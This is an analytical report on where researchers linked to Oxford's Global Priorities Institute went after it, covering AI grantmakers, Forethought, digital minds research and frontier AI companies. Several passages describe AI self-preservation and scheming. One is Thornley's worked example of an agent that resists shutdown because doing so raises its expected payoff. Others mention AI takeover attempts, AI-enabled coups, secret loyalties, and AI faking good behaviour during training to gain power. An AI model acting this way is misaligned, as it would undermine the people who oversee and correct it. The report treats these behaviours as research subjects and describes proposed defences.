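Her published work closest to GPI's subject is a paper in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*. Open Philanthropy's *Exploring Cause Prioritization in the Journal of Economic Perspectives* (2024) presents it as an explanation of how the organization chooses causes in global health and wellbeing. The paper is poor evidence that she brought this method from GPI, because the method is her employer's and Open Philanthropy was choosing causes before GPI existed. The paper also predates her move to AI and biosecurity.

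### Longview Philanthropy and the Forethought Foundation

Zach Freitas-Groff came to AI grantmaking through the Forethought Foundation. He is an AI programme officer at Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors and makes its own grants. Longview's page *Dr Zach Freitas-Groff* lists the Forethought Foundation among the bodies that supported his economics doctorate at Stanford. He was a Global Priorities Fellow under the foundation's programme. Searches found no post or fellowship for him at GPI.

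His work is nonetheless closer to GPI's later research than that of any current Coefficient Giving grantmaker described above. Longview Philanthropy's *About* page lists his focuses as digital minds, the governance of AI by middle powers (countries with some weight but less than the United States or China), and making the future better once AI has transformed society. In a May 2025 forum post under the name zdgroff, he announced funding for work on digital sentience. He manages Longview's fund for that field and has said that his main aim with it is a good long-term future, assuming AI does not take over. He had published a paper on how long policy changes last before joining Longview, so he was already interested in long-run effects.

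Michael Aird directs Longview's AI programme, which has ten staff, and the donors it advises make the final decisions about their own money. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* puts the money Longview directed in 2025 at over $60 million, more than double the 2024 figure. It also reports that a running total on Longview's website rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million by June 2026. None of these figures shows how much Freitas-Groff handles.

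At least two of his colleagues took a similar route. Tyler John had held a Forethought Foundation fellowship (Longview Philanthropy, *Dr Tyler John*), and Gavin Weinberg, a managing director who concentrated on strategy and AI grantmaking, had worked at the foundation (Longview Philanthropy, *Gavin Weinberg*). Neither was on Longview's team page in November 2026. Counting the three as GPI people would overstate the institute's importance to AI funding, though someone interested in MacAskill's influence would have good reason to count them.

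Toby Newberry, a Parfit Scholar in 2022, can't be placed at a funder or anywhere else. Searches found no later post for him.

### The team that compared catastrophic risks

For a time, Open Philanthropy had a team, Global Catastrophic Risks Cause Prioritization, whose work on AI resembled GPI's more than any of these jobs did. Favaloro oversaw this work before he moved to AI safety. Soon after the team started, Jason Schukraft told possible applicants that it was working on ways to compare grants on AI with grants on biosecurity and producing rough cost-effectiveness estimates across different areas. He warned that the results depended heavily on assumptions, such as how soon very capable AI would arrive, and that Open Philanthropy had no agreed position on such questions. One idea was to survey its senior staff regularly to find out how much their views differed.

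Open Philanthropy wound the team down in 2025. David Bernard, who led it for its last year, later wrote on the EA Forum that it "never really achieved product-market fit", meaning that it had not found work that the rest of the organization needed enough. The programme teams already had broad responsibilities, knew more about their areas and had better contacts. Bernard's team had spent its time helping them with assorted projects and trying to improve how they evaluated grants, which most people would not call cause prioritization. The leaders on the catastrophic-risks side doubted that the team would answer their most important strategic questions and thought its members could do more good elsewhere.

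Bernard added that a separate team works better in global health, where there is more to gain from reading into a new field and building a quantitative model of it. O'Keeffe-O'Donovan had come from GPI to lead that work. If Bernard is right, GPI's kind of expertise was most useful to the funder in the part of its work furthest from AI. His account deserves weight because the leader of a closed team has little reason to exaggerate its failure. It is still one person's view, and the closure doesn't mean that the funder stopped comparing AI with other risks, since it still has to divide its budget.

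*Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data* (Bernard 2020) won a prize from GPI's 2019 summer programme, which gives Bernard a tie to GPI that the staff lists don't show. The paper tested whether researchers can work out a policy's long-term effects from results that appear sooner. According to Coefficient Giving's *David Bernard*, he joined the funder in January 2024, after a doctorate in Paris and a job at the research organization Rethink Priorities. He now makes grants to build the field of catastrophic-risk work.

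Bernard had also engaged closely with Thorstad's argument about extinction risk. In a forum exchange about his own article on the subject, he suggested AI as the most promising reason to expect the steep, lasting fall in risk that Thorstad's opponents need for their case. He was least sure of this step, which requires AI both to reduce the other dangers greatly and to remain safe almost indefinitely. So at least one GPI researcher's argument reached someone who now makes grants, though Bernard already knew the institute.

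Berger's letter suggests another reason demand for this kind of comparison may have fallen. The funder had long tried to spend its money so that an extra dollar would do about as much good in one area as in another, which is close to the question GPI studied. With nearly every fund's budget growing in 2026, Berger wanted staff to pay less attention to such trade-offs and more to ambitious projects, including starting new organizations. But he saw a need for researchers who could turn big-picture work on AI into plans for grants, and called rebuilding an AI research team a possible priority for the year.

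## Career histories: moves into AI strategy, AI economics and digital minds research

Some people from GPI now research AI macrostrategy, the economics of AI or digital minds. William MacAskill is the best known of them. He cofounded both GPI and Forethought, so his move to Forethought is the best evidence for the idea that GPI turned into an AI research group.

### MacAskill and Forethought

MacAskill is the only one of Forethought's four founders who appears on either of GPI's staff lists. Tom Davidson had been a senior research fellow at Open Philanthropy and a research scientist at the British government's AI Security Institute, according to Lawfare's *Tom Davidson*. Max Dalton used to head the Centre for Effective Altruism and had also done research for the Future of Humanity Institute, according to The Org's *Max Dalton*. He is now Forethought's director, and Amrit Sidhu-Brar runs its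 operations.

MacAskill is a senior research fellow there, as he was at GPI. The Org's *William MacAskill* lists him as an associate professor at Oxford from 2015 to 2024. If that is right, GPI's 2025 staff page may have still included him after he left, and he may have belonged to both organizations for only a few months.

MacAskill's research subject changed more than his job title. GPI's publication list puts none of his papers under a heading for AI, and most of them are about longtermism or how to act when unsure what is right. Forethought's *William MacAskill* page lists 19 articles from August 2025 to June 2026, most of them about AI. Five of them, all published on one day in January 2026, are about international projects to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do.

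Forethought's staff think AI may soon take over AI research and speed it up enormously, which they call an intelligence explosion. They study how fast this could happen and what problems would follow, such as a small group using AI to seize power. They also work on what character AI systems should have, who should govern resources in space, and whether people could make deals with AI systems that have goals of their own.

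GPI's agenda was much broader than Forethought's. GPI's summary of its later economics agenda listed AI alongside growth, population, inequality, governance and catastrophic risks. Its researchers compared many problems, while Forethought's have largely settled on AI and ask what to do about it. GPI wanted academics to take up its questions and published in journals. Forethought shares its findings with think tanks, AI companies and policymakers, mostly through reports on its own website.

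Some of MacAskill's new work still follows closely from GPI's. His "Better Futures" series argues that people who care about the long run should put more effort into making the future very good, not only into ensuring that humanity survives. A simple model illustrates the reasoning. Let s be the chance that humanity survives and v the value of the future if it does, as a share of the best possible future. If extinction counts as zero, the expected value is s × v.

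Suppose s is 80% and v is 10%, so that the expected value is 8% of the best possible. Removing every risk of extinction would raise it to 10%, but doubling v to 20% would raise it to 16%. These figures are only an illustration, and if v were already close to 100%, preventing extinction would matter more. The argument also needs v to be something people can change today, which is harder to establish than the arithmetic. Philosophers at GPI had worked on neighbouring questions, including Wilkinson in a 2023 paper called *Can the Long Term Matter If Extinction Does Not?*

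### How much of GPI continued at Forethought

Few GPI staff seem to have moved to Forethought, which suggests that GPI did not turn into it. Fourteen people were on Forethought's team page in November 2026, and MacAskill is again the only one on GPI's lists. The lists have gaps, so one of the others could have spent a short time at GPI, but those whose backgrounds are easy to trace came from elsewhere. Mia Taylor spent three years at the Center on Long-Term Risk, finally as interim research director, according to MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers. John Bridge is a former British government lawyer who had held a fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI, according to Forethought.

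Forethought's staff compare their work to that of predecessors other than GPI. Forethought's *Careers* page likens its style and focus to those of the Future of Humanity Institute and Open Philanthropy's Worldview Investigations team, which wrote long reports on questions such as when very capable AI would arrive. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, similarly called Forethought "a spiritual successor" to those two groups. Forethought's *Donate* page does list GPI alongside them as closed organizations whose efforts inspired the founders, but a fundraising page is a natural place to name admired predecessors.

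In *A personal take on why you should work at Forethought maybe* and the comments below it, Lizka, a Forethought staff member, suggested that most of the organization's work builds on a fairly narrow set of views. She associated these views with Joe Carlsmith, formerly of Open Philanthropy, and with "Buck" and "Ryan", apparently Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. A colleague replied that most of the team did hold similar views, but mostly not because they were deferring to those people. Neither traced the views to GPI in this exchange.

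Forethought mainly got MacAskill from GPI, along with his interests and some of his contacts. Two of those contacts, Philip Trammell and Elliott Thornley, have pages on Forethought's website but are not on its team. The group Mogensen leads at LSE has a better claim to be GPI's successor, since it kept GPI's subject and most of its name.

### Forethought's claims of impact

Forethought says that 80,000 Hours, a charity that advises people on careers that do good, named Forethought's research as one of the main influences on a new ranking of the world's problems, which places extreme concentration of power second. This would be a substantial effect, because people choose careers partly on the charity's advice. But the evidence is Forethought's own report of what 80,000 Hours told it, and a statement by 80,000 Hours would be much stronger. MacAskill also cofounded 80,000 Hours, so its staff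 had reasons unrelated to GPI to read his new group's work.

Forethought's claim to advise staff at frontier AI companies has better support. One employee works with companies on ways to check AI systems for secret loyalties (hidden dispositions to serve a particular person or group) and comments on the companies' policies. Ethan Perez leads Anthropic's adversarial robustness team, according to the fundraising site Manifund. He wrote on Forethought's Manifund page that its work had been among the biggest influences on his safety research and had raised areas that he and some collaborators had not previously considered or prioritized.

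Perez's comment is unusually good evidence because he was describing his own decisions, though he did not say which papers he meant. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who recommended a grant to Forethought, wrote that important people at Anthropic and Google DeepMind thought highly of the organization. He also said he had not engaged much with its work and was relying partly on people he respected, so his comment is mainly evidence of Forethought's reputation.

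GPI can take only part of the credit where Forethought has changed minds. Nanda singled out the research on AI-enabled coups as somewhat influential, but Davidson, who discussed that research on 80,000 Hours' podcast, came from Open Philanthropy.

A commenter called Serhat questioned how much confidence the research deserves, taking Forethought's paper on an intelligence explosion driven by software as an example. Suppose that C is all the research done so far and that the efficiency of AI software, A, grows in proportion to C^r. Once AI does the research, new research arrives at a rate proportional to A, so in suitable units

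dC/dt = C^r.

Each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the one before if r is greater than 1, and more time if r is less than 1. Serhat pointed out that the estimates of r for computer vision ranged from 0.8 to 2.4, so they are compatible with either outcome. He also objected that podcast views and influence among like-minded researchers do not show that any real danger has decreased.

Funders seem to have been less worried. Forethought reported raising $5.2 million in twelve months, with recommendations from Longview and Coefficient Giving. Zach Freitas-Groff, a Longview grantmaker and former fellow of MacAskill's Forethought Foundation, wrote one of Forethought's published testimonials.

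### The economists: Trammell and Carey

Philip Trammell raised a different doubt about an intelligence explosion in *Will Parallelization Limits Delay an Intelligence Explosion?*, published in July 2026. He argues that millions of automated researchers may speed up progress less than their number suggests, because somebody has to divide the work, coordinate it and combine the results. If nine-tenths of a project can be shared out but the rest has to happen in sequence, even unlimited researchers could finish it only ten times as fast. He also argues that models of an intelligence explosion should include how good people and machines are at splitting up work, an ability that could itself improve.

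Trammell was a scholar and affiliate at GPI, not a salaried researcher. Stanford HAI's *Philip Trammell* dates from when he was finishing his doctorate at Oxford and about to start as a postdoc at Stanford's Digital Economy Lab. He is now a research scholar at the lab, as Stanford's *Philip Anthony Webb Trammell* confirms. According to Epoch AI's *Phil Trammell*, he is also a senior researcher at Epoch AI, a research group that measures and forecasts AI progress.

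Trammell's research changed very little when he moved to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab. GPI's publication list includes a paper he wrote with Anton Korinek on economic growth under transformative AI, and another with Leopold Aschenbrenner on growth and existential risk. According to the lab, he now studies how far research depends on experiments that must be done in sequence, and how the speed and order in which technologies arrive affect the risk of catastrophe. One of the two economists he works with there is Charles Jones, who was a GPI affiliate. In 2025 Trammell also helped organize a course on the economics of transformative AI.

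In August 2026 Trammell and three co-authors at Epoch AI reported that official statistics had understated US economic growth by about 0.3 percentage points, and estimated that the gap could grow to 2 percentage points by 2028. The statistics miss most of the income Nvidia generates in the United States, because it designs its chips there but pays other companies to make them. Anyone who uses those statistics to measure AI's economic effects could therefore underestimate the effects.

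Daniel Carey, who also co-wrote that report, may be the Dan Carey whom GPI listed as a predoctoral fellow in economics in 2025. The name, the field and the connection with Trammell all fit. The match is probable but unconfirmed, because Epoch AI's page *Daniel Carey* describes him only as a researcher interested in the economics of transformative AI and doesn't mention GPI. If it is right, two of the 25 salaried researchers on the staff lists, rather than one, joined AI research groups.

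In an October 2026 report, Carey estimated that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in semiconductor supply. He used input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other, to follow chips through the economy. He then modelled a crisis over Taiwan and a separation of the Chinese and American supply chains. Governments could use the estimate when setting trade policy, though there is no sign yet that any has.

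### Thornley and agents that accept shutdown

Elliott Thornley, now a postdoc at MIT, explains how he hopes to design AI systems that will not resist being switched off (Future of Life Institute, *Elliott Thornley*).

An AI system with almost any goal has a reason to stay on, because it can achieve more while running. Thornley proposes to address this problem by training agents to have preferences only between outcomes in which they run for the same length of time. Such an agent prefers more success to less for any given running time, but has no preference between a short run and a long one. Thornley proved that an agent that meets this condition and some other plausible ones will ignore how its actions affect the chance of each running time.

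Suppose an agent will produce 2 units of work if someone switches it off early and 10 if it finishes, and each outcome has a 50% chance. It could resist, which would cost 1 unit of work either way but cut the chance of an early shutdown to 10%. An ordinary agent compares

- cooperating: 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 10 = 6
- resisting: 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.2

and resists. Thornley's agent compares the two actions separately for each running time. Cooperating gives 2 instead of 1 if the run is short, and 10 instead of 9 if it is long, so it cooperates. The example works only because resisting costs something. It also assumes that training can produce the right preferences, and Thornley and his co-authors have shown this for simple agents and are now trying larger experiments.

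*Risk-Averse AIs*, Thornley's June 2026 article with MacAskill, discusses a second idea, which is to make AI systems cautious. Thornley draws on a theorem by the economist Matthew Rabin, which shows that for someone with ordinary expected-utility preferences, slight caution about small bets implies extreme caution about large ones. If they would refuse an even bet to lose $100 or win $110 however rich they were, they must also refuse an even bet to lose $1,000 or win any amount at all.

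An attempt to take over the world would be a very large gamble. Thornley therefore hopes to find a level of risk aversion that would deter badly behaved AI systems from trying it, while still letting well-behaved ones take enough risk to be useful. The method would offer less protection against a system that was almost certain to succeed, because that system would face little risk.

Thornley's influence depends on whether engineers adopt his proposals, because he does not decide what any company builds. His influence is therefore hard to separate from that of his papers.

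### Butlin, Caviola and Saad

Three people from GPI are now prominent in research on digital minds. One is Patrick Butlin. MATS's *Patrick Butlin* lists him as senior research lead at Eleos AI, a nonprofit that studies whether AI systems are conscious and what might be good or bad for them. He is on neither GPI staff list, but the University of Oxford's *Patrick Butlin* shows that he was a research fellow at GPI.

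Butlin and his collaborators have developed a way to assess AI systems for consciousness that doesn't depend on asking them. They work out which features a conscious system would have under each scientific theory of consciousness, then check AI systems for those features. For example, if a theory implies that a conscious system must monitor its own perceptions, they look for that kind of monitoring. The results are only as good as the theories, which scientists developed mainly by studying people and other animals.

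*Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (Butlin and Lappas, 2025) raises the concern that researchers might create large numbers of conscious systems and cause them to suffer. Theodoros Lappas works partly for Conscium, a company active in this field.

Butlin's employer, Eleos, also has unusual access to Anthropic, a frontier AI company. Eleos evaluated the welfare of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 in 2025, according to Digital Minds Newsletter's *Digital Minds in 2025*, and later contributed an outside review of Claude Mythos. It is unclear from the newsletter's reports whether Butlin took part in either. Anthropic had earlier supported *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, a report Butlin co-wrote while at GPI.

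The psychologist Lucius Caviola was a senior research fellow at GPI from 2023 to 2025. According to his website, he is now an assistant professor in the social science of AI at the University of Cambridge, where he directs a digital minds lab. Counting him, 13 of the 25 researchers are known to hold university posts, and at least six (24%) work largely on AI.

Bradford Saad's current position is less certain. His page still lists GPI. Oxford's philosophy faculty listed him in June 2026, but the title page of a 2025 report he wrote with Caviola appears to give his affiliation as Cambridge. He may have had ties to both universities.

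Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 experts in early 2025 for *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025). The median expert gave a 90% probability that digital minds are possible in principle. Most gave at least a 4.5% probability that a conscious AI system would exist in 2025, and at least 50% that one would by 2050. However, many respondents worked on digital minds or related subjects, and people who think machine consciousness is impossible are less likely to choose that work, so the figures are better evidence of opinion within the field than of what scientists in general believe.

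Saad and Caviola also help write the Digital Minds Newsletter, which covers research, jobs, grants and events. This gives them some influence over which work newcomers see and where they apply.

### When they began working on AI

Only some of these seven people first turned to AI at GPI.

| Person | Tie to GPI | Early evidence of work on AI | When it began |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill | Senior research fellow | *What We Owe the Future* (2022), which discusses AI | At GPI, but his main work on AI came at Forethought |
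| Trammell | Scholar and affiliate | Papers on AI and economic growth | While linked to GPI |
| Carey | Probably a predoctoral fellow | Epoch AI report, August 2026 | Unknown |
| Thornley | Scholar, then postdoctoral fellow | Fellowship at the Center for AI Safety, 2023 | Between his two periods at GPI |
| Butlin | Research fellow | Report on AI consciousness, 2023 | Probably before GPI |
| Caviola | Senior research fellow | Posts on digital minds, 2024 | Probably at GPI |
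| Saad | Senior research fellow | Paper on digital suffering, 2022 | Before GPI |

According to OOC DTP, an Oxford doctoral training programme, Thornley was a Parfit Scholar and wrote his thesis on population axiology, the study of how to rank outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. He finished in 2022 and spent part of 2023 at the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. While there, he wrote on his forum profile, under the name EJT, that he was thinking about corrigibility. He joined GPI as a postdoc later that year. In his profile from then, he wrote that his work so far had mostly been about future generations but that from now on it "will mostly be about AI".

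So Thornley had turned to AI by the time GPI hired him as a postdoc. GPI may still have contributed to his method. His shutdown proposal depends on agents that lack a preference between some pairs of options, and one of his 2022 papers was about a closely related idea, imprecise comparisons between populations. He learned to work with such comparisons as a doctoral student with GPI's support, though Oxford's philosophy faculty taught him too.

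Saad and Butlin also seem to have started working on AI before they joined GPI. Saad and the philosopher Bradley wrote a paper on digital suffering that came out in 2022, and Saad was not yet on GPI's staff that June. Butlin led a team that published a long report on AI consciousness in 2023, according to GESDA's *Patrick Butlin* (2025). GPI's publication list includes his papers from 2024 and 2025 but not that report, so he probably wrote it at the Future of Humanity Institute, where he worked before GPI. GPI expanded its work on AI by hiring Thornley, Saad and Butlin, who had already begun working on it.

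Caviola is a better example of someone who changed direction at GPI. His doctorate was about moral attitudes towards animals, and on his forum profile, which has posts from 2024, he described his interest in how society will react to advanced AI as recent. But he had spent part of 2022 and 2023 at New York University visiting Jeff Sebo, who works on the moral status of animals and AI systems. Caviola may have become interested in digital minds there, and then found the time and colleagues to study them at GPI.

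## Career histories: visitors and affiliates at frontier AI companies

The two best-known people with GPI connections to have worked at frontier AI companies had loose ties to the institute. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher who once visited GPI, helps Anthropic decide what character its Claude models should have. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who studied economics, was a research affiliate. He spent about a year at OpenAI, then became famous for a hedge fund and an essay on AI. Neither went straight from GPI to an AI company, and the jobs they held in between explain much of their later careers.

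### Carlsmith's ties to GPI

The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) quoted Carlsmith on its jobs page as a past research visitor who had "learned a lot" and received excellent feedback, but it gave no dates or topic. His CV, *Carlsmith CV*, omits the visit. The most likely date is 2018. He was in Oxford for the 2017–18 academic year, as a doctoral student from New York University and a research assistant to the philosopher Toby Ord, and GPI ran its first summer programme for visitors in 2018. If he took part in that programme, he probably stayed for weeks rather than months, as the 2019 visitors did. GPI's *Call for Applications* for 2019 offered to pay for travel and lodging and let applicants propose their own projects.

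He had a longer connection to GPI through his doctorate, which Greaves supervised from 2019 to 2023 with Jeff McMahan, who was on GPI's board of advisors. The papers he lists from his thesis are about infinite ethics, the idea that we live in a computer simulation, and what people can infer from the fact that they exist. None is mainly about AI. His scholarship came from the Future of Humanity Institute, not GPI, and Greaves, as an Oxford professor, could have supervised him even if GPI had never existed.

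### What Carlsmith wrote at Open Philanthropy

Carlsmith began a three-month trial at Open Philanthropy in autumn 2018 and stayed until autumn 2025, so he wrote his whole thesis while working there. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he describes joining and later leading the Worldview Investigations team, which examined the beliefs behind the funder's priorities. An early slogan summed up those beliefs as "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad". He wrote long reports on how much computing power it takes to match a human brain (2020), whether AI systems that seek power could cause an existential catastrophe (2021), and whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training to gain power later (2023).

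Those reports are three of the four publications on his CV. The fourth, a 2025 book chapter called "Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI", covers the same subject as the 2021 report, so nearly all his formal work on AI came out of Open Philanthropy. His essays also added to his reputation. He wrote most of them in his own time, though he thanks Open Philanthropy for accommodating them. In spring 2025 he gave two talks at Anthropic, on automating safety research and on the welfare of AI systems, and one at Google DeepMind. When he joined Anthropic that November, its staff could judge him by years of his writing.

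On power-seeking AI, ideas passed most clearly from the funder to the institute. Carlsmith presented the subject at GPI in May 2021, a month after he finished his report on it, and his later chapter appeared in the GPI philosophers' volume *Essays on Longtermism*. Comments from GPI's researchers may have improved his argument, but they did not set him to work on it.

### Carlsmith's job at Anthropic

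Carlsmith works on Claude's constitution, which sets out how Anthropic intends the model to think and behave. Forethought's *Joe Carlsmith* also describes this as his job. The work gives him a more direct part in shaping a widely used AI system than any former GPI employee is known to have, though outsiders can't tell which parts are his.

Carlsmith has acknowledged a serious objection to the value of this work. An AI system that tried to take over the world would almost certainly be disobeying its constitution, so the hard problem may be getting AI systems to obey any document at all. He gives this some weight, but replies that even an obedient system could do great harm if its instructions were badly thought out, like King Midas's wish. Some behavior also falls between plain obedience and open defiance, and the wording could matter there. A constitution could also affect dangers other than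 disobedience, such as people using AI to seize power.

He joined Anthropic even though he put the chance that the technology destroys humanity's future at 10% or more. He wrote that a wiser world would not let any company, including Anthropic, try to build superintelligence yet, but he thought that Anthropic probably did more good than harm and that he could help there.

He doesn't mention GPI in his explanation of the move. That is only weak evidence, because a farewell to an employer is an unlikely place to thank an institute he had visited years before. He does say that he was already hoping for a chance to work out what he thought about AI before he joined Open Philanthropy, and that the job gave him one. By his own account, he did most of his thinking about AI there.

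### Aschenbrenner's work on growth and risk

Aschenbrenner's research for GPI is easier to identify than Carlsmith's. He writes on his personal website, *For Our Posterity*, that he did research on economic growth at GPI "in a past life". Goldman (2025), in *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy*, says Aschenbrenner interned there while at Columbia University. Yeoh introduced him as a GPI researcher in *Leopold Aschenbrenner in conversation with Ben Yeoh* in 2021, the year he graduated, and GPI listed him as a research affiliate in June 2022. His association with GPI therefore lasted at least a year and probably more than two, but it is unclear how many hours he worked or whether GPI paid him.

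In *Existential risk and growth* (2020), which he wrote alone, Aschenbrenner asked whether economic growth makes a catastrophe more or less likely. Trammell joined him for a revised version in 2024. Goldman seems to mean this version when she describes a paper they wrote together during the internship.

*Existential risk and growth* (Aschenbrenner and Trammell, 2024) gives two reasons why faster technological progress may be safer in the long run. One is that humanity spends less time at each dangerous stage. If a stage carries a 0.2% risk of catastrophe each year, the total risk is about 18% over 100 years, but about 10% if progress is twice as fast and the stage lasts 50 years. This argument works only if the danger depends on how long humanity stays at that stage. Faster progress would not reduce the risk if each new invention carried its own risk however quickly it arrived.

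The other reason is that richer people will give up more consumption for safety, because an extra purchase matters less to them and they have a better future to protect. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) writes the yearly risk in this version as

m = m̃ × C^ε × x^β,

where C is consumption, x is the share of output that people don't set aside for safety, and m̃, ε and β are constants. Take ε = 1 and β = 2. If consumption doubles while people go from setting nothing aside to setting aside 40% of output, x falls from 1 to 0.6 and the risk becomes 2 × 0.36 = 0.72 times what it was. Risk can therefore rise while people are getting richer but still spending little on safety, and fall once they spend more.

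The result depends on people noticing the danger and being able to act on it together. *The Economics of p(doom)* also points out that if AI systems' values become fixed before anyone realizes that growth is raising the risk, people may never take the precautions. Aschenbrenner's early version allowed for a worse case, in which risk grows so fast with the economy, and research yields so little, that catastrophe is eventually unavoidable.

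GPI probably had some influence on Aschenbrenner's paper. In 2018 a GPI working group was already asking how the catastrophic risks of new technologies change the best rate of growth, which is very close to his question. But the paper was circulating by September 2019, when Marginal Revolution's *Existential risk and growth* (2019) praised its 44 "brilliant" pages, repeated a rumour that he was about 17, and asked readers who knew him to put him in touch. He may have taken the question from GPI, or GPI may have noticed that he was already working on it.

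### From the FTX Future Fund to OpenAI

Aschenbrenner next worked at the FTX Future Fund, the charity of the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, on a small team that included MacAskill. Goldman credits the effective altruism movement with leading Aschenbrenner there. He had cofounded Columbia's effective altruism group, so he had a way into that network without GPI, though his GPI paper may also have helped.

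The fund collapsed with Bankman-Fried's company in November 2022. The Decoder's *Aschenbrenner's AI thesis could be correct, his timing and leverage were not* says Aschenbrenner left before the collapse, but that is hard to reconcile with his recollection, quoted by Goldman, that "from one day to the next, it was all gone".

In 2023 Aschenbrenner joined OpenAI's new "superalignment" team, which sought ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. AI systems are commonly trained using people's judgments of their answers, a method that may fail once people can no longer tell good answers from bad. His growth paper had addressed a different problem. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who was also working at OpenAI, recalled that Aschenbrenner took up a stalled proposal to mark ChatGPT's text so that others could identify it, and pushed the company to act. There is no sign that he controlled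 a budget or set the team's direction.

OpenAI fired him in April 2024 for leaking internal information. He said he had shared a harmless planning document with three outside researchers, and that the real reason was his memo criticizing the company's security. OpenAI denied that his security concerns had led to his departure.

### Aschenbrenner's essay and fund

Two months later he published *Situational Awareness: The Decade Ahead*, a 165-page essay. He argued that AGI would arrive soon if more data and computing power kept improving AI as they had so far, and that the United States had to take the technology and its security seriously or risk falling behind China. According to Goldman, investors, policymakers and national security officials passed the essay around, so it probably reached more people with power over AI than anything GPI published.

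GPI seems to deserve only a small share of the credit for the essay. An AI governance specialist told Goldman that it skilfully presented what people inside the leading AI companies already believed. If so, his year at OpenAI and his friends in the industry were more important sources than his research in Oxford. The growth paper and the essay can both be used to argue against slowing down, but for different reasons. The paper argued that growth could shorten the time spent in danger and make society rich enough to pay for safety, while the essay stressed competition with a rival country.

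At about the same time, he started a hedge fund, Situational Awareness LP. Its first backers included Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, and the investor Nat Friedman. Patrick Collison reportedly met him at a dinner in 2021, and Friedman got in touch after reading one of his blog posts in 2023, but neither account mentions GPI.

The fund grew enormously on borrowed money and nearly failed in July 2026. *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that it had reached $45 billion, while Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch* gave a figure of more than $20 billion before the crisis. The two figures may differ because they count borrowed money differently. When chip stocks fell, Aschenbrenner's lenders demanded more collateral, and he had to sell most of the fund's publicly traded investments to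 the investment firm Citadel at a discount. By November the fund managed more than $10 billion, including a stake in Anthropic worth an estimated $5 billion, and he was discussing borrowing again.

That is about ten times what Coefficient Giving expected to give for AI safety and biological risks in 2026, but the two sums are not equivalent. A grantmaker chooses which work to pay for, while a fund that buys shares from other investors gives the company no new money, though heavy buying can push up the share price and make it easier for the company to raise more. A former effective altruism strategist nonetheless told Goldman, when the fund was much smaller, that it was large enough to be "meaningfully providing capital".

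### Direct moves to AI companies

Adam Bales is the only one of the 25 salaried researchers on the staff lists known to have joined a frontier AI company. Unlike Carlsmith and Aschenbrenner, he has no known job between GPI and Google DeepMind. Emily Oehlsen worked at DeepMind before she became a GPI scholar.

The staff lists have gaps, so there could easily be others. Counting only main posts would also miss a philosopher on secondment to an AI company, an economist with a consulting contract or a professor on an advisory panel.

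This gap matters most for senior affiliates, who usually keep their university posts when they take on other roles. Charles Jones, for example, would still appear as a Stanford professor if he also advised an AI company. Nobody checked Jones or the other senior affiliates for such roles when compiling these figures, so the figures don't show whether they have any.

### Why the famous cases mislead

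Carlsmith was one of many visitors to the Global Priorities Institute (GPI), which hosted 24 in 2018–19 alone. People notice his visit and Aschenbrenner's affiliation because of what the two did later. If GPI had hosted 100 people and changed none of them, but two were already heading for prominent careers in AI, those two would still get the attention and GPI would look as influential as it does now.

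The number of moves can also look too small because less famous people are harder to trace. A former visitor with an ordinary research job at OpenAI would probably not appear in *Fortune*, and might never mention having spent a month in Oxford.

A fairer sample would be everyone who took part in a programme in a given year. Forethought's *Global Priorities Fellows* lists 14 people from the Forethought Foundation's 2019 fellowship, and none of their biographies from that time mentions AI. They studied subjects such as poverty, health care and infinite ethics. At least two, Philip Trammell and Zach Freitas-Groff, now work mainly on AI, and Hayden Wilkinson became a philosophy lecturer. Tracing the rest would show what share moved into AI, although only for the foundation's fellows, not GPI's visitors.

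Individual cases can still show that people from GPI did not all push AI in one direction. Carlsmith wants the world to be able to stop companies from building superintelligence until they know how to build it safely. Aaronson fears that people who want the United States to race ahead will use Aschenbrenner's essay to justify it, whether or not Aschenbrenner agrees.

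## Written statements: what the institute, funders and AI organizations say about influence

Career histories show where people went, but seldom why a funder paid for GPI or whether an AI company used one of its papers. GPI's staff, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and Anthropic have published statements relevant to both questions. GPI's are the most detailed, but they mostly describe what it hoped to do.

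### How GPI expected to have an effect

In its plan for 2022, the Global Priorities Institute (GPI) called research its "bread-and-butter product" and wrote that it supported all the other routes to impact. For instance, GPI needed good papers to interest outside academics in its questions. On this view, producing papers also helped GPI attract people.

GPI had 15 full-time researchers at the time, and they had produced seven new working papers in the past year. None of the papers summarized in the plan was mainly about AI. They covered subjects such as moral uncertainty, the timing of donations and whether we live in a computer simulation, and offered little guidance on which AI problems to work on. Over the same year, 179 outside philosophers and economists attended GPI's three online workshops, and 26 early-career researchers joined its summer programme. Most of these participants do not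 appear on any staff list.

The plan also included more direct contact with people who made practical decisions about priorities in effective altruism. GPI feared that its work would become too "ivory-tower" and wanted these conversations to influence its own research. It also planned short, readable summaries of its papers for the effective altruism community, because several of its routes to impact depended on that community adopting its ideas. GPI recruited from the same community, so many of its readers, future staff and contacts at funders would already have known one another.

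GPI had no agreed numerical measures of progress. It wrote that it had a reasonably clear idea of what it wanted to have helped bring about in about fifty years, but in the meantime it used crude indicators, such as its number of published papers. These didn't measure a paper's quality or its effect on philanthropy. In 2021 GPI began to design better measures, but it put the project on hold when its research manager resigned. If staff had kept a list of funders who used their work, it would now be the best evidence of GPI's influence on funders. Without one, the lack of known examples is weak evidence that no funders used the work.

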